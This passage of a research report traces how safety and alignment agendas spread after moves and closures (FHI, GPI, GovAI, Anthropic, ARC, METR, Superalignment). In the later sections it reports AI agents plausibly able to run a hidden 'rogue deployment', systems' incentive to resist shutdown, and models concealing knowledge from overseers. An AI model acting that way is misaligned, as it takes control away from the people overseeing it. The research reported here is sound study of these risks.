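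That conclusion needs some care because the mathematicians in the model maximise their income. Their departure shows that these fields had become worse places to make a career, but the fields may still have had plenty of good problems. Published papers are also an imperfect measure of productivity when journals have limited space. An American whose paper lost its place to a better Soviet one counts as less productive even if he had the same ideas as before.

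Both groups of economists found that established researchers gained little on average. Their results differ for newcomers, who entered the émigré chemists' fields but avoided the émigré mathematicians' fields. Moser and colleagues suggest that the mathematicians competed for journal space and other resources that could not expand quickly. Chemistry had more room because the number of patents is not limited and American inventors had been relatively inactive in the fields the émigrés entered.

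### Citations to work done before a move

Patents and paper counts do not show whether anyone took up a newcomer's ideas. Ganguli looked at this more directly by tracking American citations to papers that Russian scientists had published between 1980 and 1990, before they could emigrate freely. She matched each emigrant's paper with a non-emigrant's by field, year, the authors' earlier citations, whether they had written with foreigners, and other factors, which gave 1,224 pairs. She excluded citing papers with a Russian co-author, so that emigrants could not raise the count by citing themselves or having collaborators do it.

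After the move, the emigrant's paper received about 0.03 more American citations a year than its match, or about one extra citation a year for every 33 papers. The difference appeared after roughly two years and faded a few years later. It is small, but the papers were already old and had collected only about 1.3 American citations each before the move.

Ganguli also compared American cities and found that each additional emigrant in a city and field was associated with citation growth about 20 percentage points faster. She treats this as suggestive, since emigrants may have chosen cities where interest was already rising. Her comparison of matched pairs can't rule out differences missing from the records, such as better English or a planned collaboration. She also had to date each move by the scientist's first paper from an American address, which could be well after the person arrived.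 The published *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli, 2015) reports the same two positive effects and again finds that they differ by field.

In the draft, emigrants in the life sciences and chemistry spread ideas more than those in physics. In mathematics, the emigrants' papers did slightly worse in the first five years, which is consistent with Americans avoiding Soviet specialities. However, only about 3% of the pairs were in mathematics.

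In *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, Ganguli (2014) reports that the gains went mainly to papers that were already well cited and to work that Americans could already read in translation or in international journals. This makes it less likely that emigrants mattered because they brought texts that nobody could get. Ganguli thinks they passed on the unwritten knowledge that makes a paper usable, but her data can't rule out that they may just have drawn attention to good work that busy people had overlooked.

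### The colleagues who stay

The dismissals of 1933 also show what happens to a group when it loses some of its members. In a draft of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) tracked the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. By the end of 1934, the government had dismissed about 13% of the chemists, 14% of the physicists and 18% of the mathematicians. The losses were very uneven. Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians, but no chemists.

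Waldinger did not find that the mathematicians who stayed at Göttingen fell behind those at universities that lost nobody, as they should have if good colleagues make a scientist more productive. He found no such effect even among people with the same speciality in the same department. In the published version, Waldinger (2012) adds that very eminent scientists made no difference to their local colleagues' output either.

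By contrast, a scientist in the draft who lost a co-author of average quality became about 12.5% less productive in physics and 16.5% less in chemistry, wherever the co-author had worked. The loss affected only scientists who had written with that co-author in the previous four years. Those who lost a highly productive co-author also published fewer papers outside that collaboration. The abstract of the 2012 version does not mention co-authors, so these percentages are less certain than the finding about departments. Waldinger notes that a study of deaths among life scientists found no larger drop in productivity for recent co-authors than for earlier ones.

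The result for departments is less surprising given that only 3% to 5% of the papers had two authors from the same university, so most of these scientists did not work with their local colleagues on research. Waldinger's data also stop in 1938, too early to show slower damage. According to another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal to doctoral students, who did not yet have a professional network elsewhere. Those who lose most when a department loses its best scientists may therefore be students who have published little.

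### Fields that lose a leader

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a subfield when its leading scientist dies early. The working-paper version covers 452 academic life scientists. Early deaths are useful for studying this because scientists don't time them to suit the state of the field, as they may with retirement or a new job.

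Azoulay and colleagues found that after a subfield's leader died, the leader's collaborators published much less in it. In their working paper, articles by people who had never worked with the leader rose by 8.6% on average. Many of these authors were new to the subfield and drew on different earlier literature, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader, and that some leaders keep control of their fields for too long.

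They also found that intellectual differences, personal ties or control over resources still kept outsiders from entering some subfields. A leader's allies can presumably keep reviewing papers and grant applications after the leader has gone. Subfields therefore differ widely around the 8.6% average. That average also comes from life science, where many trained people work just outside any given topic and could move into it.

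### What spinouts inherit

The evidence on spinouts comes mostly from companies. Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997. The more capable a parent company was when its employees left to found a new one, the more knowledge the new company had and the more likely it was to survive. Parents that were strong in both technology and opening new markets produced fewer spinouts than parents strong in only one, possibly because employees leave when their employer can't use their good ideas.

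Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, used data on every company that entered the laser industry up to 1994. They too found that spinouts inherit knowledge from their parents, and that this knowledge shapes the new companies at the start. A company can still change its products later as it hires people from elsewhere.

Both studies have a selection problem because no outside event determined who founded these companies. A strong parent company can hire better engineers, who might have founded successful companies wherever they had worked, so some of the apparent inheritance may be due to their talent.

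Whether knowledge spreads may also depend on where people go. Ganco (2013) found that complex technical knowledge was less likely to reach rival firms through the employees they hired, but that it may still reach startups created by former employees. Founders can build an organisation around what they know, while someone who joins a rival has to fit new methods into its existing ones.

*Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal* (Hoetker and Agarwal, 2007) examines how knowledge from disk-drive companies spread to other firms after those companies left the industry. The knowledge still spread, but imitators had more trouble copying it once they could no longer use the working company as a template. A patent or manual leaves out many small decisions that people can see in a running business. However, companies don't leave an industry at random, so interest in a failed firm's technology might have declined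 even if the firm had survived.

### Which findings should hold for alignment research

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over than their size. A 31% rise in chemical patents over several decades is a poor basis for estimating how many alignment papers would follow a similar move. The arrival of the German chemists and Soviet mathematicians increased the number of people in the United States who worked on their subjects, but most members of an alignment diaspora were already working in the field. When an OpenAI alignment researcher joins a nonprofit, the total number of alignment researchers stays the same.

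Waldinger's result for co-authors should apply better to alignment teams than his result for departments, because members of these teams often write papers together. Breaking up a team therefore probably does more damage than the dismissals did to the average German department. But the dismissed scientists could hardly work with colleagues in Germany again, whereas Irving and Brown-Cohen kept publishing together from different organisations. The damage should be smaller where former colleagues can still share drafts than where confidentiality rules stop them.

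The finding about doctoral students should also hold in AI safety, at least for junior researchers who depend on close supervision, which preprints do little to replace. Closing an institute could therefore leave fewer people able to continue its agenda, even if all its senior staff find good jobs elsewhere.

Competition for journal space should matter very little in a field that publishes preprints, but competition for salaries and readers' attention will remain. It could even increase when people leave companies for nonprofits, because their salaries then come from the same few foundations that support everyone else. If Coefficient Giving would not otherwise have spent Resolution's $160 million grant on alignment, the grant may draw new people into the field, as happened in chemistry. If the money would otherwise have gone to other groups, mathematics is the better comparison. A funder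 could also help bring in new people by paying for junior posts, since newcomers produced most of the growth in American chemistry.

Ganguli's result can't fully apply to alignment research, because researchers can already read one another's preprints without anyone emigrating. But the effect she found was strongest for papers that Americans could already get, so a researcher's arrival may still lead new colleagues to read work they had overlooked. Unpublished company research is closer to the Soviet case, though a former employee may not be free to talk about it. It would also be hard to study, because a count of alignment papers would miss whatever companies keep private. Moser and colleagues faced a similar problem with émigré physicists, whose work was often secret and rarely patented, and chose chemistry partly for that reason.

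The finding that outsiders enter a field after its leader dies is a poor guide to most events in AI safety. Leike left OpenAI but went on leading alignment work at Anthropic, so he could still hire people and influence what they studied. Even when a leader stops working, a small field has fewer trained outsiders ready to enter. The finding is more relevant when a whole group gives up control of an agenda's money and jobs, though newcomers would then need funding and jobs from elsewhere.

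Alignment spinouts probably inherit their early questions and methods, as laser companies did, because founders start with what they know. Their survival is much weaker evidence of what they inherited than it is for disk-drive companies, which have to sell disk drives, because a nonprofit can survive for years on a grant from a funder who trusts its founders. Having a working example to copy should matter little for proofs and much more for training experiments like DeepMind's, where a new group would learn a lot from watching the people who ran them.

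Timing may be the part of this evidence that applies least to AI safety. American chemists benefited most about twenty years after the émigrés arrived, and much of that benefit came through people who entered the field after 1933. Soviet papers gained citations after about two years, but the gain was small and temporary. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, as the founders of Resolution think it might, alignment researchers would have time for the small, early effect but probably not for the large, later one.

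## University centres that closed: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute

Researchers began leaving the Future of Humanity Institute long before it closed in April 2024, so there has been time to see what became of the questions they took with them. There is less evidence for the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, which closed in July 2025.

### How FHI worked

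Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with a three-year grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and one of Oxford's largest donors. The institute lasted 19 years. At first Bostrom had three salaried researchers, including Sandberg, who recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. FHI received larger and less restricted grants after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the risks of advanced AI. Just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff.

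Bostrom wanted to protect his researchers from the usual demands of academic life. According to Ough, they did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals fell over the years. In return they accepted contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends the short contracts, arguing that FHI could not otherwise take a chance on unusual candidates, because Oxford could hardly dismiss anyone. He thinks perhaps 30% of people had their first contract extended. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected, in an online discussion of Sandberg's report, that such contracts also put off established academics, who would have to give up a permanent post.

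In 2018 FHI added a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. FHI had found that many applicants for its ordinary jobs were too attached to one narrow topic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, ran the programme.

According to Sandberg, FHI usually found a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, attracted other people to it, and moved on once work on it could continue without FHI. The institute's main early subject was the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. It wound most of this work down from about 2010, when AI and global catastrophes had come to seem more urgent. Because FHI extended so few contracts and moved on from old topics so readily, many of its people and ideas would have dispersed even if Oxford had not intervened.

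### The freeze and the closure

The Faculty of Philosophy's freeze in late 2020 badly damaged an institute that relied on short contracts. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts and 30% had stayed, about 12 would have been left three years later. In practice, the faculty sometimes allowed a new hire after negotiation, but Ough reports that by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

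In January 2023 a critic found a 1996 email in which Bostrom called black people less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published it himself with an apology, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to his duties. A few months later the faculty decided not to renew FHI's remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who asked him to return his computer.

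Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. In its statement to Ough, it said that it regularly considers how best to organise research, that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had played no part. Chris Timpson, who chaired the faculty from 2018, declined an interview, so the faculty's account is mostly missing.

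Former staff disagree about who was to blame for FHI's closure. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Carrick Flynn wrote that Oxford had killed FHI. He had needed 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier dealt with the faculty for four years, thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause. Cotton-Barratt similarly criticised Bostrom in his August 2021 resignation letter for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg mostly blames bureaucracy but admits that FHI neglected university politics. These accounts partly describe different years. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes the two sides could have repaired the relationship while he was there, but perhaps not later.

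Nobody seems to have objected to FHI's research questions during its quarrel with the faculty, and other people at Oxford went on studying them. For the spread of FHI's agendas, this matters more than who started the quarrel. The recorded complaints are about hiring rules, travel forms, email accounts and a SIM card that FHI forgot to cancel. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, adds that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world, which is a disagreement about standards of success.

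### AI governance

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe led a research group on it at Yale from 2016 and a programme at FHI from 2017. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) succeeded both.

According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the team left Oxford in 2021 after its director, Dafoe, had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI could not remain an Oxford centre without him. GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly to reduce paperwork and partly because most of its members worked elsewhere. University rules therefore did push the team out, but it might have stayed longer if DeepMind hadn't wanted to hire Dafoe.

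The move let GovAI avoid the freeze. GovAI reported much more freedom to hire and raise money, and it raised $3.8 million in 2021. It stayed in the same building as FHI, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still an FHI research fellow when GovAI announced its relaunch. At the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI at its peak, and it spent $11.9 million that year, according to GovAI (2026). By then it had moved its British office from Oxford to London.

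When GovAI relaunched, it said its mission and core research would stay the same. They did for a while, but its work has since become more practical. Its papers from 2021 include a history of the attempt in the 1940s to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 2025 its researchers studied how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States (the total costs are similar). GovAI still does surveys and economics research, as it did in its earlier programme, but history is not among its main areas of work for 2025. Some of this change would probably have happened at Oxford too, because governments had started asking for advice.

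Leaving the university also raised a new concern about conflicts of interest. When GovAI first announced that Dafoe would help lead it while working for DeepMind, a reader asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI promised that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from decisions. By the relaunch, Garfinkel was running the organisation and Dafoe was advising it.

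Several people who built the team have since taken jobs elsewhere, and GovAI's *Team* lists their current posts. Dafoe is a senior director at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, went to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of AISI and an adviser to the British prime minister. Cullen O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI. Toby Shevlane runs a company that uses AI for forecasting, which is further from the original agenda.

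GovAI has its own offshoot, a $15 million foundation for cooperative AI, which is about helping AI systems and people work together. The foundation grew out of a paper that Dafoe and colleagues published in 2020. Dafoe is a founder and trustee, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Hammond, the researcher who had to return his computer, is the foundation's research director.

AI governance research has also returned to Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, thanks Robert Trager for his advice. He leads GovAI's work on international governance and co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which is outside the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford was right that its researchers would continue some of FHI's work, although the largest group had left by then.

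### Existential risk studies

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. FHI studied such risks from the start, and in 2008 it held a conference that brought together many of the early researchers. The agenda gained a second university centre in 2012, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, became CSER's first executive director.

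The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded CSER. They had careers outside FHI, so CSER was not a spinout in the sense that GovAI was. Ó hÉigeartaigh brought experience of running a similar institute, and CSER and FHI continued to work together. Cambridge took up FHI's agenda while FHI kept pursuing it, so Oxford lost little beyond an administrator. Ó hÉigeartaigh now directs a programme on AI at another Cambridge centre and sits on GovAI's board.

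The best-known people who worked on existential risk at FHI went to different organisations. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), an introduction to existential risk for general readers, works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Bostrom became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which studies how present actions may affect the very long term. The initiative's director registered it as a company in August 2023, months before the faculty refused to renew FHI's contracts.

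Work comparing many different risks has weakened because Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh now concentrate on AI. FHI's results encouraged this shift. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long humans have survived to put an upper limit on the natural rate of extinction. If asteroids and volcanoes were likely to kill everyone in any given century, people would probably not have lasted this long. Most of the danger must then come from human activities, and researchers who accept that have good reason to specialise in AI or engineered diseases.

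Many of FHI's concepts spread without anyone changing jobs. One is the *unilateralist's curse*, which applies when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories can each publish a dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

A laboratory can use this argument after reading one paper, so its popularity reveals little about where FHI's staff went.

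### Technical alignment

In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. Much of the early work was theoretical, on questions such as how to keep a powerful system isolated or stop it from resisting interruption. Armstrong is now chief mathematician of a start-up he co-founded, which is trying to develop fundamentally safe AI. He appears to be working on the same problem, but a company also needs a product, so he probably judges success differently now.

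Owain Evans changed his methods while he was still at FHI. In 2017 he was working on how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. By 2021 he was studying how to develop AI that does not lie, and with two research scholars he helped create a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers. He later founded Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley with the same name as his 2021 paper. Its researchers often train a language model on a narrow task and look for unexpected changes in the model's behaviour. Evans clearly stayed interested in honest AI after leaving FHI, but he had started studying language models before he left, so leaving can't have caused that change.

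Katja Grace, Evans, Dafoe and others asked AI researchers in 2016 when they expected machines to outperform people. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 and found that researchers expected human-level AI sooner than before. The questions had to change as little as possible so that the answers could be compared.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a collection of specialised AI services could do most of what people want from superintelligence, with less need for a single system pursuing its own goals. He is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe.

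Ough notes that Jan Leike, after his time at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together, so it is hard to say how much of it came from FHI. Unlike the governance researchers, FHI's alignment researchers never left as a team. They had several small agendas, which no single organisation inherited.

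### Digital minds

Research on digital minds concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests, and what people would owe them if they did. Bostrom wrote about the subject in 2006, but FHI started a programme on it only in its last years, under the philosopher Robert Long. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Long and others examined how far existing AI systems have the features that matter according to the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They assumed that running the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness.

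Work on the topic could continue at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) when FHI closed. GPI's publications list includes Butlin among its staff, and he and Long co-wrote, with others, a 2024 paper on whether AI welfare deserves serious attention now. Other GPI researchers examined the assumption about computation. Andreas Mogensen, for example, wrote about how to resist a well-known argument for it, which imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist, raised questions about how the public might react to AI that seems sentient. GPI therefore extended the agenda, but it closed 15 months after FHI.

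Long had meanwhile co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that works on the possible welfare of AI systems, and Butlin later joined him there. Researchers have now continued work on the central question after the closure of two institutes. A specialised nonprofit has less reason to pursue Bostrom's more abstract puzzles, such as whether running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience.

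### Topics that found no clear successor

FHI had handed over or dropped some subjects itself. The reinsurer Amlin had paid it to study whether insurers created a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models, and another Oxford institute took over the work. Research on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software, had spread beyond FHI by the time of a joint workshop in 2023.

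Sandberg's programme on *grand futures*, which used physics to work out the limits of what civilisations could achieve, depends heavily on him. Most of its results were still in his unpublished book when FHI closed, and it is not obvious who would continue the work if he stopped. Research on *anthropic reasoning*, which corrects for the fact that people can only observe a world in which they exist, may also lack a host institution. Teruji Thomas at GPI wrote a critique of one of FHI's best-known ideas in this area, but GPI later closed too.

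The freeze and the university's rules also prevented some projects from starting. Jan Kulveit led a team at FHI that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, and he wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered a grant, but Oxford's rules made it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used the money to hire outside software engineers.

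No successor has reproduced FHI's mix of subjects, where a philosopher might have lunch with a biologist and an AI researcher. At the wake for FHI in an Oxford pub, Ord suggested that nothing might replace it, and that this might be all right.

### The Global Priorities Institute

In April 2024, a commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called GPI the closest thing to FHI still at Oxford. GPI opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and later psychology. It belonged to the same faculty as FHI but fitted in better, and many of its papers appeared in journals that philosophers and economists already respected. GPI closed anyway and gave no reason in its farewell statement, so its reasons may have differed from FHI's.

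It was also not a copy of FHI. David Thorstad, one of its philosophers, criticised a central argument for putting existential risk first. Suppose each century has value $v$ if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones together is $v/r$. Now suppose somebody removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by $fr$, so the expected gain is

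$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

If the same danger returns every century, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. The gain becomes astronomical only if the risk falls sharply later on, as many people who worry about existential risk expect. Thorstad argues that they need to justify this expectation.

GPI also studied how to keep AI systems from resisting being switched off, a question that Armstrong and researchers at MIRI had worked on years earlier. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Elliott Thornley proposed training systems to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they would not give up anything to influence the timing. He and his colleagues then tested the idea on simple artificial agents. He could start from published papers, so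 the work did not need anyone to move from FHI or MIRI.

The research agendas that GPI left online cover all three disciplines. The 14 young economists from its training programme could spread its questions to departments that would never have hired a specialist in global priorities. But these economists need publications that future employers will value, and may drop GPI's questions if work on them doesn't produce any.

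GPI published the destinations of these trainees but not of its researchers. Apart from Butlin, the easiest person to trace is the philosopher William MacAskill, who went to Forethought Research, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. He also directed the similarly named Forethought Foundation, a separate, earlier charity project that supported academics and students in global priorities research while GPI was running. Forethought Research took up some of the same concerns about the long-term future and narrowed them to AI. Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, also works there.

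### How much credit FHI deserves

Sandberg claims that FHI was extremely good at producing successors, although many are unlike it or have different goals. GovAI used to be an FHI team, former staff founded Truthful AI and helped found Eleos AI, and an FHI administrator helped set up CSER. Sandberg is right that many of these organisations differ from FHI, since most have a much narrower subject.

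It is harder to know how many of these groups would exist if FHI had never opened. GovAI's earliest forerunner was at Yale, and governments would have needed advice on AI anyway. Open Philanthropy funded FHI, GPI and GovAI, so the field's growth may owe as much to that funder's consistent interests as to FHI. Sandberg himself says that FHI was often not the only early group working on a topic, and that its outside associates did most of the work to build some fields.

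Alumni wrote most of this history. Sandberg warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, and Moorhouse compiled a much-praised list of FHI's insights. Outside journalists also relied on insiders. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quoted FHI's closing statement on the closure and the fields it had helped to create. Ough interviewed many former staff and reported their criticisms of Bostrom, but his magazine discloses that it receives money from FHI's biggest funder.

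Insiders' accounts also tend to include the people who did well, because a director at DeepMind or an adviser to the prime minister is easier to find than a research scholar who left for an unrelated job. GovAI does count its less successful cases. About 60% of the people who complete its fellowships have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later, and the rest are mostly studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields. FHI's alumni have published no such figure, so the share who continued the institute's work is unknown.

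## Leaving a company: founding a new organisation or joining a rival

FHI's last researchers had to leave because Oxford closed the institute. Most of OpenAI's safety researchers could have stayed, because the company usually reassigned people when it broke up their teams. Some of those who left founded an organisation, which let them choose its agenda but required them to find money and access to models. Others joined a rival, usually Anthropic, which already had money and models but also had its own research plans.

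### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 after nearly five years. He founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine other employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic raised $124 million, which Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put at about 6.5 times the average Series A, usually a young company's first large round of investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's centre for existential risk, led the round.

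When Anthropic (2021) announced its funding, it listed its staff's earlier research. Much of that work came from OpenAI, and Anthropic continued three lines of it in its first papers.

One idea that spread this way was *scaling laws*, which predict how a language model improves as its developers make it larger or train it on more data. Amodei and his future co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish helped work out the 2020 version. In that version, a standard measure of the model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model. A model ten times the size therefore has about 16% less error, provided it also gets enough data and computing power. At Anthropic, the founders applied this approach to alignment. One of the company's first papers, from December 2021, measured how several ways of training a helpful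 assistant improved as the model grew.

Another was *circuit-based interpretability*, which traces how small groups of connected neurons produce a network's behaviour. At OpenAI, Chris Olah and his colleagues had worked mainly on networks that recognise images. They found, for example, neurons that detect curves and others that detect cars from their wheels and windows. At Anthropic, Olah turned to language models. In 2022 Anthropic reported progress in reverse-engineering small ones and an early explanation of how large ones continue a pattern. When a word appears a second time, part of the model locates its first appearance and copies whatever followed it.

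The founders also continued work on *learning from human feedback*. In experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one they preferred. Researchers trained a model to predict these choices, then trained the robot to do what the model predicted people would prefer. Anthropic used the same method to make a chatbot more helpful and less harmful.

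Anthropic's founders kept the questions and most of the methods they had worked on at OpenAI, and mainly changed the systems they studied. The company's early papers are consistent with this, although a company raising money has a reason to stress what its staff achieved elsewhere. OpenAI also continued the human feedback agenda and used it to train ChatGPT. The split therefore gave the field a second company working on human feedback, without adding a new approach.

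### From OpenAI to ARC, and from ARC to METR

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that began with theoretical research and did not need to train its own large models. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and led the 2017 research on human preferences, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

ARC's early work was on eliciting latent knowledge, the question that had drawn Christiano away from debate. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives the example of a model that predicts security-camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the picture will look normal, even though its internal calculations reflect the robbery. ARC wanted a way to make such a model report the robbery. The visitor found the idea convincing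 as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach. It wants to calculate how often a model would do something disastrous from the model's internal structure, rather than by sampling its answers. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion answers, testers would need to sample about a billion to expect to see even one case. ARC's *matching sampling principle* holds, roughly, that for any kind of network such a calculation can be as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing power. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes building an estimator that a model cannot fool, then training the model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably low. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

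ARC also had a team that tested real models, ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, who had run the human debate experiments at OpenAI. The team became independent in 2023 and took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Very little of the debate agenda survived the moves from OpenAI to ARC and then to METR. Barnes had been studying whether people could supervise an AI system by judging arguments, but METR measured what AI systems could do. It inherited people and a general worry about losing control of AI, which is too little to count as carrying the debate agenda forward.

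METR's own agenda has changed too. METR writes that it has historically measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to full research projects. It later prototyped a way for companies to decide in advance which safeguards they would need at different levels of model capability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them.

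By 2026 METR was inspecting OpenAI, the company that Barnes and Christiano had left. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR has also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

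Christiano, meanwhile, went into government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* lists him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. He later became a senior adviser at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He is now running ARC again, and in September 2026 he returned to OpenAI in a supervisory role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. According to the Foundation, he is a full member of its board and safety committee but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government role, he has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

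### The Superalignment team and its plan

Several of the people who instead joined a rival company came from OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run the research needed for more capable systems.

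The team first had to make sure it could trust the automated researcher. It would need a training method that worked on tasks too hard for people to judge. It would search the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI counted the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

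### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known experiment concerned the training method. Like debate, it was about how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly in 2023 because no such models existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They worked in three steps:

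1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on those imperfect labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do at best.

To score a method, they calculated the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

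If the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is $15/30$, or one half. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher.

Burns and his co-authors hoped that the large model already had most of the relevant ability from its earlier training, so that the labels would only need to show it which task to do. It could instead have copied its teacher, including the mistakes. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its first stage of training as the smallest. The large models nearly always did better than their teachers, by an amount that depended on the task.

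On 22 sets of language questions, the largest model recovered about a quarter of the performance gap when trained on the smallest model's labels. The team then changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own answers, even where they disagreed with the labels, which raised the figure to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, labels from the smallest models were almost useless. Training in stages helped there, with each model providing labels for a slightly larger one.

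The third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, was the closest of the three to how companies align their models, and it gave the worst results. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and teaching in stages did not help. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without improvements.

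They also found that a large model could start well and then get worse as it learned its teacher's mistakes, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. More encouragingly, larger models copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did.

The paper lists two weaknesses in its own comparison with superhuman AI. First, large models learn from text that people wrote, so they have already seen human-level answers to many of these questions, and superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. Second, future models will have a detailed picture of how people think, so they may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

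### The dispute over computing power

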